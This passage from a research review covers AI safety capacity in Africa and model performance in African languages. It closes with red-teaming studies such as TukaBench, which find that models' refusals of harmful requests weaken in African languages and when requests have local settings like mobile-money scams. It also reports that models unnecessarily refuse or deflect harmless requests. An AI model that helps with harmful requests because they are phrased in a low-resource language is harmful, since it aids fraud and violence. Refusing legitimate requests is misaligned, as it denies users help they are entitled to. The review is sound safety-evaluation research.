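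Governments can restrict sharing too. The essay cites a January 2025 US rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, with exceptions for 18 allies, none of them African. The rule did not cover weights already published, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The rule is better evidence of how quickly access can change than of a barrier African researchers face today.

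Adan and colleagues found the same dependence in the projects they studied. The African-led Uhura project tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in six African languages. It received free credits from OpenAI, where several of its authors worked. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of support. None of the company programmes offers long-term access that renews automatically, so researchers usually have to reapply. A group can therefore test one model well but be unable to test its successor. Researchers who depend on a company's credits also have a reason to avoid offending it, though Adan and colleagues report no case of a company suppressing a finding.

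None of the twelve projects had documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one. This matters more for safety than for most AI research, because the leading laboratories' strongest models are unreleased, and a test can influence a release decision only if it happens before release. Most researchers outside Africa lack this access as well. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best proprietary ones, so they still suit much research on how models work. *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption* reports that Cassava Technologies has begun to host Nvidia's open Nemotron models in Africa, but as a managed service, which normally returns answers without giving users access to the model's internals.

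Joining an official test does not necessarily solve the problem. In the Network's February 2025 exercise, Kenyan staff graded and analysed answers in Swahili. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. There is no record of Canada doing so either, so national income alone does not explain the division of work, and both countries may have chosen their roles. Adan and colleagues describe the Kenyan participant as an AI safety institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, which goes further than earlier accounts of Kenya's capacity, but they found no evidence that it has dedicated compute.

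The Brookings essay suggests that African researchers could bargain for access by offering skills that developers lack, such as testing models in many African languages. This could work for language testing, where the skill is scarce and developers can see its value. It would be less useful to an African researcher who wants to study deception in English and has no special advantage there.

### Papers, supervision and travel

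Paywalls are a poor explanation for low participation. Most AI safety papers are free to read as preprints, in open conference proceedings or on the websites of laboratories and research groups. Adan and colleagues studied twelve projects, all of which have a version that is free to read. They found these projects partly by searching open archives, so the sample favours free papers, but AI researchers publish most of their work in those archives.

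Publication fees are also a limited obstacle, because posting a preprint is free. Some open-access journals charge authors, and conferences charge for registration, but a researcher can share a safety finding with its likely readers without paying a journal. It is harder to learn which questions are worth asking, get criticism of a draft and find someone to write a reference than to publish.

The evidence that supervision matters is plausible but indirect. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and ethics what prevented them from doing studies with human participants. They ranked lack of time first, followed by lack of funding and lack of access to participants. Weak mentorship and poor professional incentives affected junior researchers most. The study covers one kind of research and is not specific to Africa. But if supervision matters at institutions with many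 safety researchers, it probably matters more at a university with none.

African universities also have few people to spare for a new field. Manouan and colleagues report a shortage of qualified science teachers, and fewer than a quarter of African higher-education students take science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Many skilled graduates then leave for the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a programme, funded by Google's charitable arm, that aims to improve the teaching of advanced AI, starting in South Africa with lecturers from five universities. Better general teaching could produce more potential safety researchers, but they would still need supervisors who work on safety. The Global Center's oversubscribed courses suggest that many people want to enter the field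 and the bottleneck comes after the introductory stage.

Travel restrictions make it harder to find such people abroad. The Brookings essay names cost and strict visa requirements as reasons African researchers miss out on safety networks, but gives no figures for either. The formal barriers have grown. In June 2025 the United States suspended most entry by nationals of seven African countries, including Sudan and Somalia, and stopped most visitor and student visas for three more. From January 2026 it extended the visitor and student restrictions to Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania and several other African countries. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, met in San Diego in December 2025 and added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some attendees had trouble getting visas.

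These restrictions came too late to explain low participation in earlier years. They did not cover Kenya and South Africa, where several of the continent's safety groups work, but they affect anyone at AI Safety Nigeria who wants to attend a meeting in California. Measuring the effect would require conference organisers to publish how many authors of accepted papers applied for visas, how many were refused and how many never applied.

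African researchers can also meet at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine-learning gathering, which took place in Lagos in 2026. They can find peers and some supervision there, and a safety workshop at the Indaba would cost much less than sending the same people to California. But it cannot fully replace contact with the laboratories that control access to unreleased models.

### Grants for safety and for language data

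Funders have published too little to show what share of safety money reaches Africa. Through a wider programme on AI for development, Canada's IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) support the Cape Town hub and the paper that proposed an African safety institute. In November 2023 the British government announced £80 million for such work in Africa with Canada and other partners, including £38 million of its own. Not all of this was safety funding, because the programme also covers research laboratories, skills and uses of AI in public services.

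Other grants are also hard to classify. A group of African and European organisations began a four-year AI governance project in 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project*). The project aims to bring African perspectives into global AI rules, which counts as safety work only under a broad definition. In July 2025, the Ford Foundation approved a $1 million grant, running until 2028, for a cooperative of African language-technology companies. The cooperative could produce tools that safety testers need, but the grant is not for safety work.

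In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that year), the field's largest private funder, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. This was one call by one funder, so the field's total is considerably larger. Estimating Africa's share would require knowing where the recipients are and deciding how to count Africans who work abroad.

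Funding for African language data is easier to trace. The main recent example is LINGUA Africa, which the Masakhane African Languages Hub runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) reports cash grants of $50,000 to $250,000, with cloud credits of up to $400,000 for some projects. The programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The organisers chose 26, or about one in thirty.

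If every winner received the maximum, the cash would total $6.5 million, but the real total is lower because the Masakhane African Languages Hub gave some winners only compute. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) reports that an earlier call, in January 2026, sought datasets for 50 languages with money from the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm, IDRC and FCDO. Two of the main funders of African safety work therefore also pay for language data.

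The winning projects in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Organisations in Africa lead 21 of the 26 projects. No project title mentions AI safety, but ten mention health or medicine, and several projects will produce the kind of clinical language data that Nigatu and colleagues lacked for their translation study. Some of this funding will therefore help safety testing, although that was not its purpose.

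The comparison shows that donors will pay for African AI research when they can see a use for it. No comparable figures exist for safety applications, so it doesn't show that donors have rejected good African safety proposals. A lack of money would be a convincing explanation if funders received hundreds of applications and accepted very few. If they received only a handful, the larger problem would be a lack of supervisors or people ready to lead a project. Funders could settle this by publishing the number of applications by country.

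Basic safety testing costs little by comparison. The smallest LINGUA cash grant, $50,000, would pay for the seven-language test described above about seven times, even on a model that reasons at length. But all twelve projects in the study by Adan and colleagues ran on temporary resources, and their teams have no assurance that they can repeat the work when developers release new models. Funders that want regular testing would have to pay a permanent team's salaries for several years.

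### Government priorities

Without foreign donors, African governments would have to pay those salaries, but most present AI mainly as a way to develop their economies. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. It also covers the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union. It rates each country's documents for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety.

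Iluobe and Selvan rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy, and in the speeches and statements of every government except Morocco's, which they rated medium. Attention to safety varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
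| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments largely overlook AI safety. Their ratings support a milder claim, since seven of the 13 national strategies score medium or higher. The type of document also matters. Ethiopia's strategy gives safety fairly high attention, while its leaders' speeches give it little. Iluobe and Selvan made the ratings by judgement and do not report how often two readers agreed. They left out some statements because of language difficulties, and they count twelve countries with strategies in their introduction but thirteen in their description of the method.

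They distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers disinformation, bias, surveillance and other near-term harms, from "structural" safety, which covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic control and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They found that governments that discuss safety mostly discuss proximate risks. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risk, and Kenya's discusses job losses and the power of technology platforms, but sustained discussion of structural risks is largely absent.

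The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that African governments neglect safety more than others do, and Iluobe and Selvan accept that putting adoption first is not unique to Africa. The link between government priorities and research is also uncertain. What ministers say does not determine what doctoral students study, especially when foreign donors pay for much of the field. Government priorities probably matter more for public institutes and for membership of bodies such as the Network.

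Low participation may also be part of the reason African governments give AI safety low priority. Wiaterek and colleagues say that AI safety remains a background issue for many of these governments, far behind economic growth, and that the governments lack research on how AI risks would appear in their own countries. If so, low priority and low participation make each other worse.

### Whether safety is a luxury good

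One defence of these priorities, which Iluobe and Selvan consider, is that AI safety is a kind of luxury good, something people spend a larger share of their income on as they become richer. A government that lacks nurses, teachers and reliable electricity has few officials to spare, and on this view it sensibly assigns them to certain and urgent problems. It can turn to uncertain or distant dangers from AI once it has met basic needs.

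Iluobe and Selvan think this argument has some merit but is incomplete. They reply first that the most important AI risks for Africa are immediate. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and countries are becoming dependent on foreign technology in ways that will be difficult to reverse. Waiting could therefore be worse than acting early.

This is a good answer to the claim that the risks lie in the future, but a weaker one to the claim that resources are scarce. Malaria is also a present danger, and a health ministry must still decide whether its next dollar would save more lives if spent on bed nets or on testing a medical chatbot. The reply is also a better argument for spending on proximate risks, which governments already discuss, than for spending on misalignment research, particularly if laboratories elsewhere will publish their solutions. A poor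 country's government could reasonably leave misalignment research to richer countries and pay only for work they are unlikely to do, such as testing AI systems in its own languages and clinics.

The second reply is that politics partly creates the conflict between safety and development. African leaders tend to speak very optimistically about AI, and large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. Safety may therefore seem to conflict with development more than it does. Iluobe and Selvan cite research on companies' influence over policy in general, but their own documents do not show that companies shaped the African strategies. To test this, someone could compare drafts of a strategy from before and after officials consulted technology companies.

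In some cases safety costs so little that it hardly conflicts with other priorities. A ministry that buys a medical chatbot gets less from it if it gives dangerous advice, so a test costing a few thousand dollars helps make the purchase worthwhile. The Brookings essay similarly suggests that researchers seek money from health, education and agriculture programmes by showing how AI failures would undermine them. This money could pay for tests of the systems those programmes use, but the programmes would be a poor source of funding for research on loss of control, which has no obvious connection to any one of them.

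## How well language models handle African languages

A chatbot that misreads a request in Hausa or Tigrinya cannot judge whether the request is dangerous, so anyone testing the safety of its answers first needs to know how well it understands and writes the language. The main evidence comes from controlled tests in which a model answers the same questions in several languages. Models almost always score lower in African languages than in English. Researchers usually say this is because developers train models on very little text in African languages, and because the models split text in some of those languages into far more pieces than English text.

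### Training text

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a public collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian makes up 13.3% of the collection and French about 7%, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%. Their share of a model's training data is probably even smaller, because developers add a great deal of English.

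The little text available in African languages is concentrated in a few of them. Moroccan Arabic has the most documents in FineWeb2 of any African language, followed by Afrikaans, with Swahili fourth. *AfroBench* (2023), a set of tests in 64 African languages, compares scores with the amount of text available for 14 of them. Swahili, with over 2.4 gigabytes, scored highest, and Wolof, with about 5 megabytes, scored lowest.

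Azime and colleagues ranked the same 14 languages by how much text each has in FineWeb2 and by how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored in each. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.85 for identifying a text's topic and 0.64 for translation. They treat these results cautiously because 14 languages is a small sample. The amount of text also isn't the whole explanation, since Google's Gemini 2.0 identified topics in Amharic about as well as in English but did much worse when translating into Amharic. Azime and colleagues suspect the cause is how models split Amharic's script.

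### The token tax

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 to 260,000 pieces. Developers usually build this vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the adjacent pair that appears most often in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens, but words from a language that barely appears in the sample stay split into several. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is named for the burden this places on speakers of such languages.

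Tokenizers split Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ge'ez script, into especially many tokens. Each character combines a consonant with a vowel, and the script has 33 basic consonants with seven forms each. Computers normally store a Ge'ez character as three bytes and an English letter as one, so a tokenizer that has no token for a character may split it into three.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran translations of the same passages through 11 tokenizers and counted the tokens per word.

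| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Hausa | 2.14 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Swahili | 2.49 | 1.87 | 2.08 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Zulu | 3.58 | 2.75 | 3.18 |
| Amharic | 11.92 | 8.97 | 3.04 |
| Tigrinya | 10.91 | 8.27 | 3.46 |
| N'Ko, a West African language with its own script | 10.87 | 10.87 | 10.73 |

*FIDEL* (Reda and Pinter, 2026) uses the three-word Amharic example ልጁ መስታወቱን ሰበረ, "The boy broke the mirror." At its average of 8.97 tokens per word, GPT-5's tokenizer would need about 27 tokens for this sentence, and Gemma 4's would need about nine. The five-word English version needs about six. The true Amharic counts may be lower because these words are short.

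Reda and Pinter also trained a tokenizer on text in Ethiopic languages, and it used only 1.35 tokens per word. At that rate the Amharic sentence takes about four tokens, fewer than the English one. The extra tokens that other tokenizers use for Amharic therefore come from the choice of vocabulary, not from any inherent difficulty in the language.

Amharic costs more than English on GPT-5, but by less than the 7.4 times Somide calculates. That figure compares tokens per word, and Amharic often needs fewer words to say the same thing. For the example sentence, Amharic costs about 4.4 times as much. Somide estimates that a service answering a million queries a month would pay $1.35 million a year in Amharic and $183,000 in English, assuming the same number of words in both. If Amharic always used three words where English uses five, the Amharic bill would be about $810,000.

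Extra tokens also slow down answers and take up more of the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words but only about 14,000 Amharic ones, so a long medical record that fits in English may not fit in Amharic.

Lundin and colleagues calculate that a language needing twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on. This estimate is probably too high. Only the cost of attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a passage with one another, would quadruple, and only if the passages became longer. Developers normally train on passages with a fixed number of tokens, so the total cost would roughly double.

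Developers have already eliminated many of the extra tokens that models need for text in African languages. Meta's Llama 3.1 used about nine times as many tokens per word for the Ge'ez-script languages as for English. Llama 4, with a larger vocabulary and much more multilingual training text, uses about three times as many. Tokenization of N'Ko has barely improved, except in the Chinese model Qwen 3, which needs 7.5 tokens per word. Once someone has measured the problem, a company in California can make this kind of improvement with public text, even without African researchers or partners.

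### Whether extra tokens lower accuracy

The token tax clearly raises costs, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages and five subjects, including microeconomics and international law. They compared accuracy with tokens per word for each model in each subject, making 50 comparisons. More tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50. The relationship was statistically significant in 24, and in 12 after a correction for the number of comparisons.

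The 50 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same languages and many of the same questions. Languages with little training text also tend to need more tokens, so either the lack of text or the extra tokens could explain the low scores. Lundin and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

Their results also fit poorly with Somide's token counts for Amharic. The steepest line in their results, for Llama 3.1 on microeconomics, starts at 95.3% and falls by 18.5 percentage points for each extra token per word. It predicts a score of about 50% for Swahili, at about 2.5 tokens per word, but a score far below zero for Amharic, at Somide's figure of 11.9. Either the two studies counted Amharic tokens differently or the relationship does not extend to the Ge'ez script.

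Somide looked for the same relationship in GPT-4o's scores in 15 African languages and found almost none, with a correlation of 0.04. Amharic had by far the highest token tax and averaged 59.3%, while Wolof had one of the lowest and averaged 37.0%. A comparison of only 15 languages could miss a moderate effect, but it shows that a low token tax is not enough for good performance.

Experiments that change only the tokenizer provide better evidence. In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) trained small models on Amharic and Hausa, varying one feature of the tokenizer at a time. Splitting words more finely helped in some set-ups and hurt in others. Giving related Amharic words a shared token for their root improved name recognition by nearly five points on a 100-point scale in two separate versions of the experiment. How a tokenizer splits words may therefore matter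 more than how many pieces it produces. However, most of these models had only one or two million weights, and the results may not hold for chatbots thousands of times larger.

The shortage of text is the better-supported explanation for low scores. A new tokenizer could make Amharic much cheaper to use but would do little for Wolof, which needs more text.

### Scores in English and African languages

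AfroBench-Lite, a shorter version of AfroBench, covers seven tasks in 14 African languages. The tasks include identifying a speaker's intention, solving maths problems and translating. Azime and colleagues give these averages out of 100:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
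| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

The four models score almost the same in English but very differently in African languages. A developer who looked only at English scores would think Gemma 2 was as good as GPT-4.1. This matters in Africa because Gemma's weights are free to download, which makes it attractive to organisations that cannot pay for every request.

The size of the gap depends on the task. GPT-4.1 scored only 3.4 points lower in African languages when identifying intentions and 4.9 points lower when identifying topics, but 22.5 points lower in maths and 25.8 points lower in translation. A model may therefore recognise that a Hausa message is about medicine but miscalculate the dose or make mistakes in writing the reply.

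GPT-4.1's overall gap of 14 points may be an underestimate, because some of the English scores look implausibly low. GPT-4.1 scored 71.4% on English exam questions in AfroBench-Lite, whereas Lundin and colleagues measured 88.6% for the older GPT-4o on AfriMMLU in English. GPT-4o's gap on AfriMMLU was 26 points. Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the English exam questions in AfroBench-Lite, worse than random guessing, but 97.6% in English maths. Most likely, the scoring program could not read some answers because they were not in the expected format.

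Averages also hide large differences between African languages. Gemini 2.0 identified topics in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English, but did much worse in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo. In Somide's comparison, GPT-4o averaged 74.4% for Swahili, 69.1% for Hausa, 45.2% for Lingala and 41.6% for Akan.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, although Azime and colleagues published their report in October 2026. Research on African languages often lags behind model releases like this. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (June 2026) still treats Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as recent models that earlier work had missed.

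The gap was closing quickly before then. Gemma 3's gap is ten points smaller than Gemma 2's, though both models have the same number of weights. Models that reason at length before answering also have smaller gaps. On AfriMMLU, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 15 points lower in African languages than in English, compared with 26 for GPT-4o. The best models of 2026 probably have smaller gaps than those in the table, but these results cannot show whether Wolof and Lingala have gained as much as Swahili. Running AfroBench-Lite on current models and publishing each language's score separately would show this, and would cost little because the questions already exist.

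### The four readiness levels

Azime and colleagues sorted African languages into four levels to identify which ones future safety tests should include. They based the levels on the amount of text in FineWeb2, Gemini's translation scores, the number of speakers, and whether people speak the language in a country with a national AI policy.

| Level | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin |
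| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Tswana, Twi, Tunisian Arabic |
| Emerging | 33 | Tigrinya, Wolof, Kikuyu, Akan, Moroccan Arabic |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

Every language in the top three levels except Nigerian Pidgin appears in FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages. Requiring a language to appear there is reasonable, because researchers need a common test to compare languages. Text and translation scores are also sensible criteria.

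The policy criterion is much weaker. It separates the languages poorly, because 41 of the 57 African languages in FLORES-200 meet it, and a government can adopt an AI policy without producing any text or improving any model. Moroccan Arabic, for example, has more text in FineWeb2 than any other African language and far more speakers than Tunisian Arabic, yet it ranks a level lower. Azime and colleagues do not explain why, but they list Tunisia as having a policy and Morocco as still writing one. Iluobe and Selvan, by contrast, include a Moroccan strategy in their study.

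Language policy influences which languages people use in schools, courts and official documents, and therefore how much text exists in each one. *Where Are We?* (2025), which introduces a set of African-language tests called Sahara, links differences in model performance to inequalities in data that such policies helped create.

Some placements depend on how datasets label languages. Twi is a variety of Akan, but FLORES-200 lists the two separately, and they fall into different levels. Azime and colleagues give no weights or cut-off scores for their criteria, so another team could not reproduce the levels or check how much the policy criterion affected them.

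Even with better criteria, a language's readiness would be a poor guide to how urgently it needs safety testing. Tigrinya is only "emerging", but doctors already use machine translation with Tigrinya-speaking patients. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests can reasonably start with the languages it handles best, but tests for harmful mistakes should start with languages in which people already rely on AI and it performs badly.

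### What ability tests miss

Many tests of language models in African languages use translated questions. *IrokoBench*, which includes AfriMMLU, consists of human translations of maths problems, exam questions and exercises in logical inference. Translation makes it easy to compare results across languages, but the questions reflect the interests of whoever wrote the originals. A model could answer all of AfriMMLU's economics questions correctly in Twi and still be unable to answer questions about mobile money fraud in Ghana.

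Translations can also contain mistakes. Azime and colleagues attribute Yoruba's low translation scores partly to known problems in FLORES. Other tests have inherited these problems, so some of the measured gap may come from faulty questions.

Multiple-choice tests require a model to pick a letter, but a patient or a fraudster wants a written answer. These tests also make weak models look more capable than they are, because guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Aya 23, a model designed for many languages, averaged 23.5% across the African languages in AfriMMLU, which is no better than guessing but could look like partial understanding to someone unfamiliar with the test.

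Automatic translation scores such as chrF++ count the words and character sequences that a translation shares with a reference version. A translation that drops the word "no" from a medical instruction can therefore lose very few points while reversing the meaning.

Azime and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the question. It usually did for Swahili, but for Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara it often switched to English or failed to answer properly. Users care which language the reply is in, but a model that replies in English may still have understood the question. In a safety test, evaluators would also have to distinguish a refusal from a deflection, an off-target answer that usually means the model did not understand.

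*Afri-MCQA* (2026) points out that most of these tests also leave out speech, although many people mainly speak their language and seldom write it. *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes tests in which Gemini identified the spoken African language 96% of the time, while two open-weight Qwen models did so 2% and 4% of the time. When open-weight models transcribed the recordings, their word error rates ranged from 85% to over 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that nobody said. Systems tuned for particular African languages can do much better. But a safety test that uses only typed questions would miss these errors, even if it were testing a telephone service.

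## Whether models refuse harmful requests in African languages

Developers train models, mostly in English, to refuse to help with fraud, violence and other serious harm. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages such as Zulu, as Akinode and colleagues recount. Models have changed a lot since then, so newer tests give a better idea of how much of the gap remains.

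Few benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests in African languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) selected 50 studies from about 1,500 papers and described only three benchmarks made for African languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) introduced one of them and tested it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The benchmark has only 14 requests in each language, so the difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three answers. Faruna's program also identified refusals mainly by searching for standard English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba, or a confused answer unrelated to the request, as compliance.

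### How TukaBench works

TukaBench, published in June 2026, is much larger and counts confused answers separately. It covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, with 986 requests in each language. Akinode and colleagues started from JailbreakBench, a widely used English test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and translated all 200 without changing their Western settings. They also rewrote the 100 harmful requests with African settings and translated those versions.

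Another 343 harmful requests were written locally in Nigeria. The writers did not see JailbreakBench, so that its style would not influence them. Native speakers translated the requests and adapted details such as place names, so a Swahili request might refer to a Kenyan city. The remaining 343 are variants for a separate experiment, which leaves out Xhosa.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled each answer to a harmful request as harmful, a refusal or a deflection, which neither fulfils the request nor declines it. Its labels matched those of native speakers less often in some languages than in others, so the rates are approximate.

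The main results cover 16 models. The figures for African languages average six languages and exclude Xhosa, because the developer of two of the models withdrew them before the team could finish testing them in that language.

| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Deflected: English | Deflected: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
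| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% | 38.1% | 56.3% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |

On average, models give harmful answers only slightly more often in African languages than in English. Judged by that average alone, safeguards might seem to carry over almost perfectly.

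### Why a steady harmful-answer rate is not proof of safety

On average, models refuse 78.1% of harmful requests in English, give harmful answers to 15.8% and deflect 6.1%. In African languages, they refuse 62.7%, give harmful answers to 17.2% and deflect 20.1%. The refusal rate is 15.4 percentage points lower in African languages, but the rate of harmful answers is only 1.4 points higher because the deflection rate is 14 points higher.

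A deflection prevents harm on that occasion, but it is weak evidence about the model's safeguards. A fairer comparison excludes deflections and measures how often the model gives a harmful answer when it engages with the request. In English, 158 of the remaining 939 answers are harmful (16.8%), compared with 172 of 799 in African languages (21.5%). Excluding deflections widens the gap between the two rates from 1.4 percentage points to 4.7.

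Excluding deflections changes the results most for models that deflect often. GPT-3.5's harmful-answer rate is then 41% in English and 68% in African languages, although its unadjusted rate is slightly lower in African languages. Grok-4's adjusted rate is 24% in English and 10% in African languages. By this measure, safeguards are weaker in African languages for 12 of the 16 models and stronger for Grok-4, Grok-4.3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemma 3.

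The adjusted rate also depends on the assumption that models would treat the requests they deflect like the ones they answer or refuse. Deflected requests may be harder than the rest, and some deflections may be deliberate evasion. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflects 21.9% of harmful requests even in English, which it understands well.

The harmless requests help to separate confusion from evasion, because there is less reason to evade them. Akinode and colleagues report that eight models deflected, on average, 12.6% of harmless requests in English and 27.9% in African languages. Language difficulty probably explains much of the increase. Speakers of African languages also got less help, since the models properly answered 39.6% of the harmless requests in English and 32.5% in African languages. Both figures are low partly because the requests are close to dangerous topics and the models refused many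 of them unnecessarily.

Deflections can reverse a comparison between languages. Three native speakers of each language labelled five models' answers to 50 of the harmful requests, a total of 250 answers per language.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Deflected | Harmful, leaving out deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 59% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 45% |
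| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 32% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 56% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 53% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 53% |

Amharic has the lowest harmful-answer rate before the adjustment and the highest after it. Swahili has by far the most refusals, and it is also the language of the six for which models have the most text. The Amharic figures are the least certain, because the three raters chose three different labels for 14% of the answers. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the large number of deflections in Amharic is related to how models split Amharic script into tokens.

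*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found the same pattern in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored six older models' answers to harmful requests. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8% of them. It understood 87% of the Pidgin requests and gave harmful answers to 28%.

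A model that understands a harmful request can appear safe only because it lacks the ability to comply. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 that included requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The testers left these requests out of their results because the requests measured the model's ability instead of its safety.

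### Translated and locally written requests

Akinode and colleagues break down the results of nine models by set of requests. These averages, calculated from their figures, cover English and the same six African languages:

| Requests | English: harmful | English: deflected | African: harmful | African: deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, with Western settings | 5.8% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 9.8% |
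| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Locally written | 22.5% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 23.0% |

In African languages, these models failed to refuse 25% of the translated requests and 43% of the locally written ones. In English, the locally written requests drew harmful answers almost four times as often as the JailbreakBench originals, and slightly more often than they did in African languages. Much of the weakness therefore comes from what the requests are about rather than the language they are in.

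One likely reason is that safety training contains few African examples. It may include many requests about American banks and exams but very few about the institutions a Nigerian fraudster would use, so a model may fail to recognise the harm. Unfamiliar names make a request harder to understand, which would explain the extra deflections. Developers may also have improved their models on JailbreakBench itself, which has been public since 2024.

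The locally written requests also cover a different mix of harms from JailbreakBench, which spreads its 100 requests over ten categories. Physical harm and fraud make up 59% of the local requests, with subjects such as mob justice and mobile-money scams.

However, the comparison overstates the effect of local knowledge, because the team used GPT-5.2 to filter out locally written requests that it easily refused, deliberately leaving harder ones. The adapted requests did not go through this filter, and they still raised the harmful-answer rate in English from 5.8% to 17.0%. But adapting requests often added detail, so they differ from the originals in more than their setting.

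A developer that tested only translated requests would get a misleading result. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the translated requests in the six African languages and to 12.9% of the locally written ones. Translating the test into more languages would not fix this, because it would still lack the scenarios in the locally written requests.

If a model is about as likely to help with a local scam in English as in Yoruba, a fraudster in Lagos who speaks English gains little by asking in Yoruba. Better safeguards against local harms would protect people in Nigeria even if developers improved them only in English. Safeguards in African languages matter more where people who might misuse a model speak little English, or where the harm would come from the local-language text itself, as with incitement.

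Local authors can provide the missing scenarios without an African institution running the project. The TukaBench team in Montreal hired translators through an online marketplace at $0.50 per request. Translating and adapting all 343 locally written requests for one language therefore cost about $170, excluding the original writing and the team's own time. The team also had to know that such scenarios were missing and find people who could supply them.

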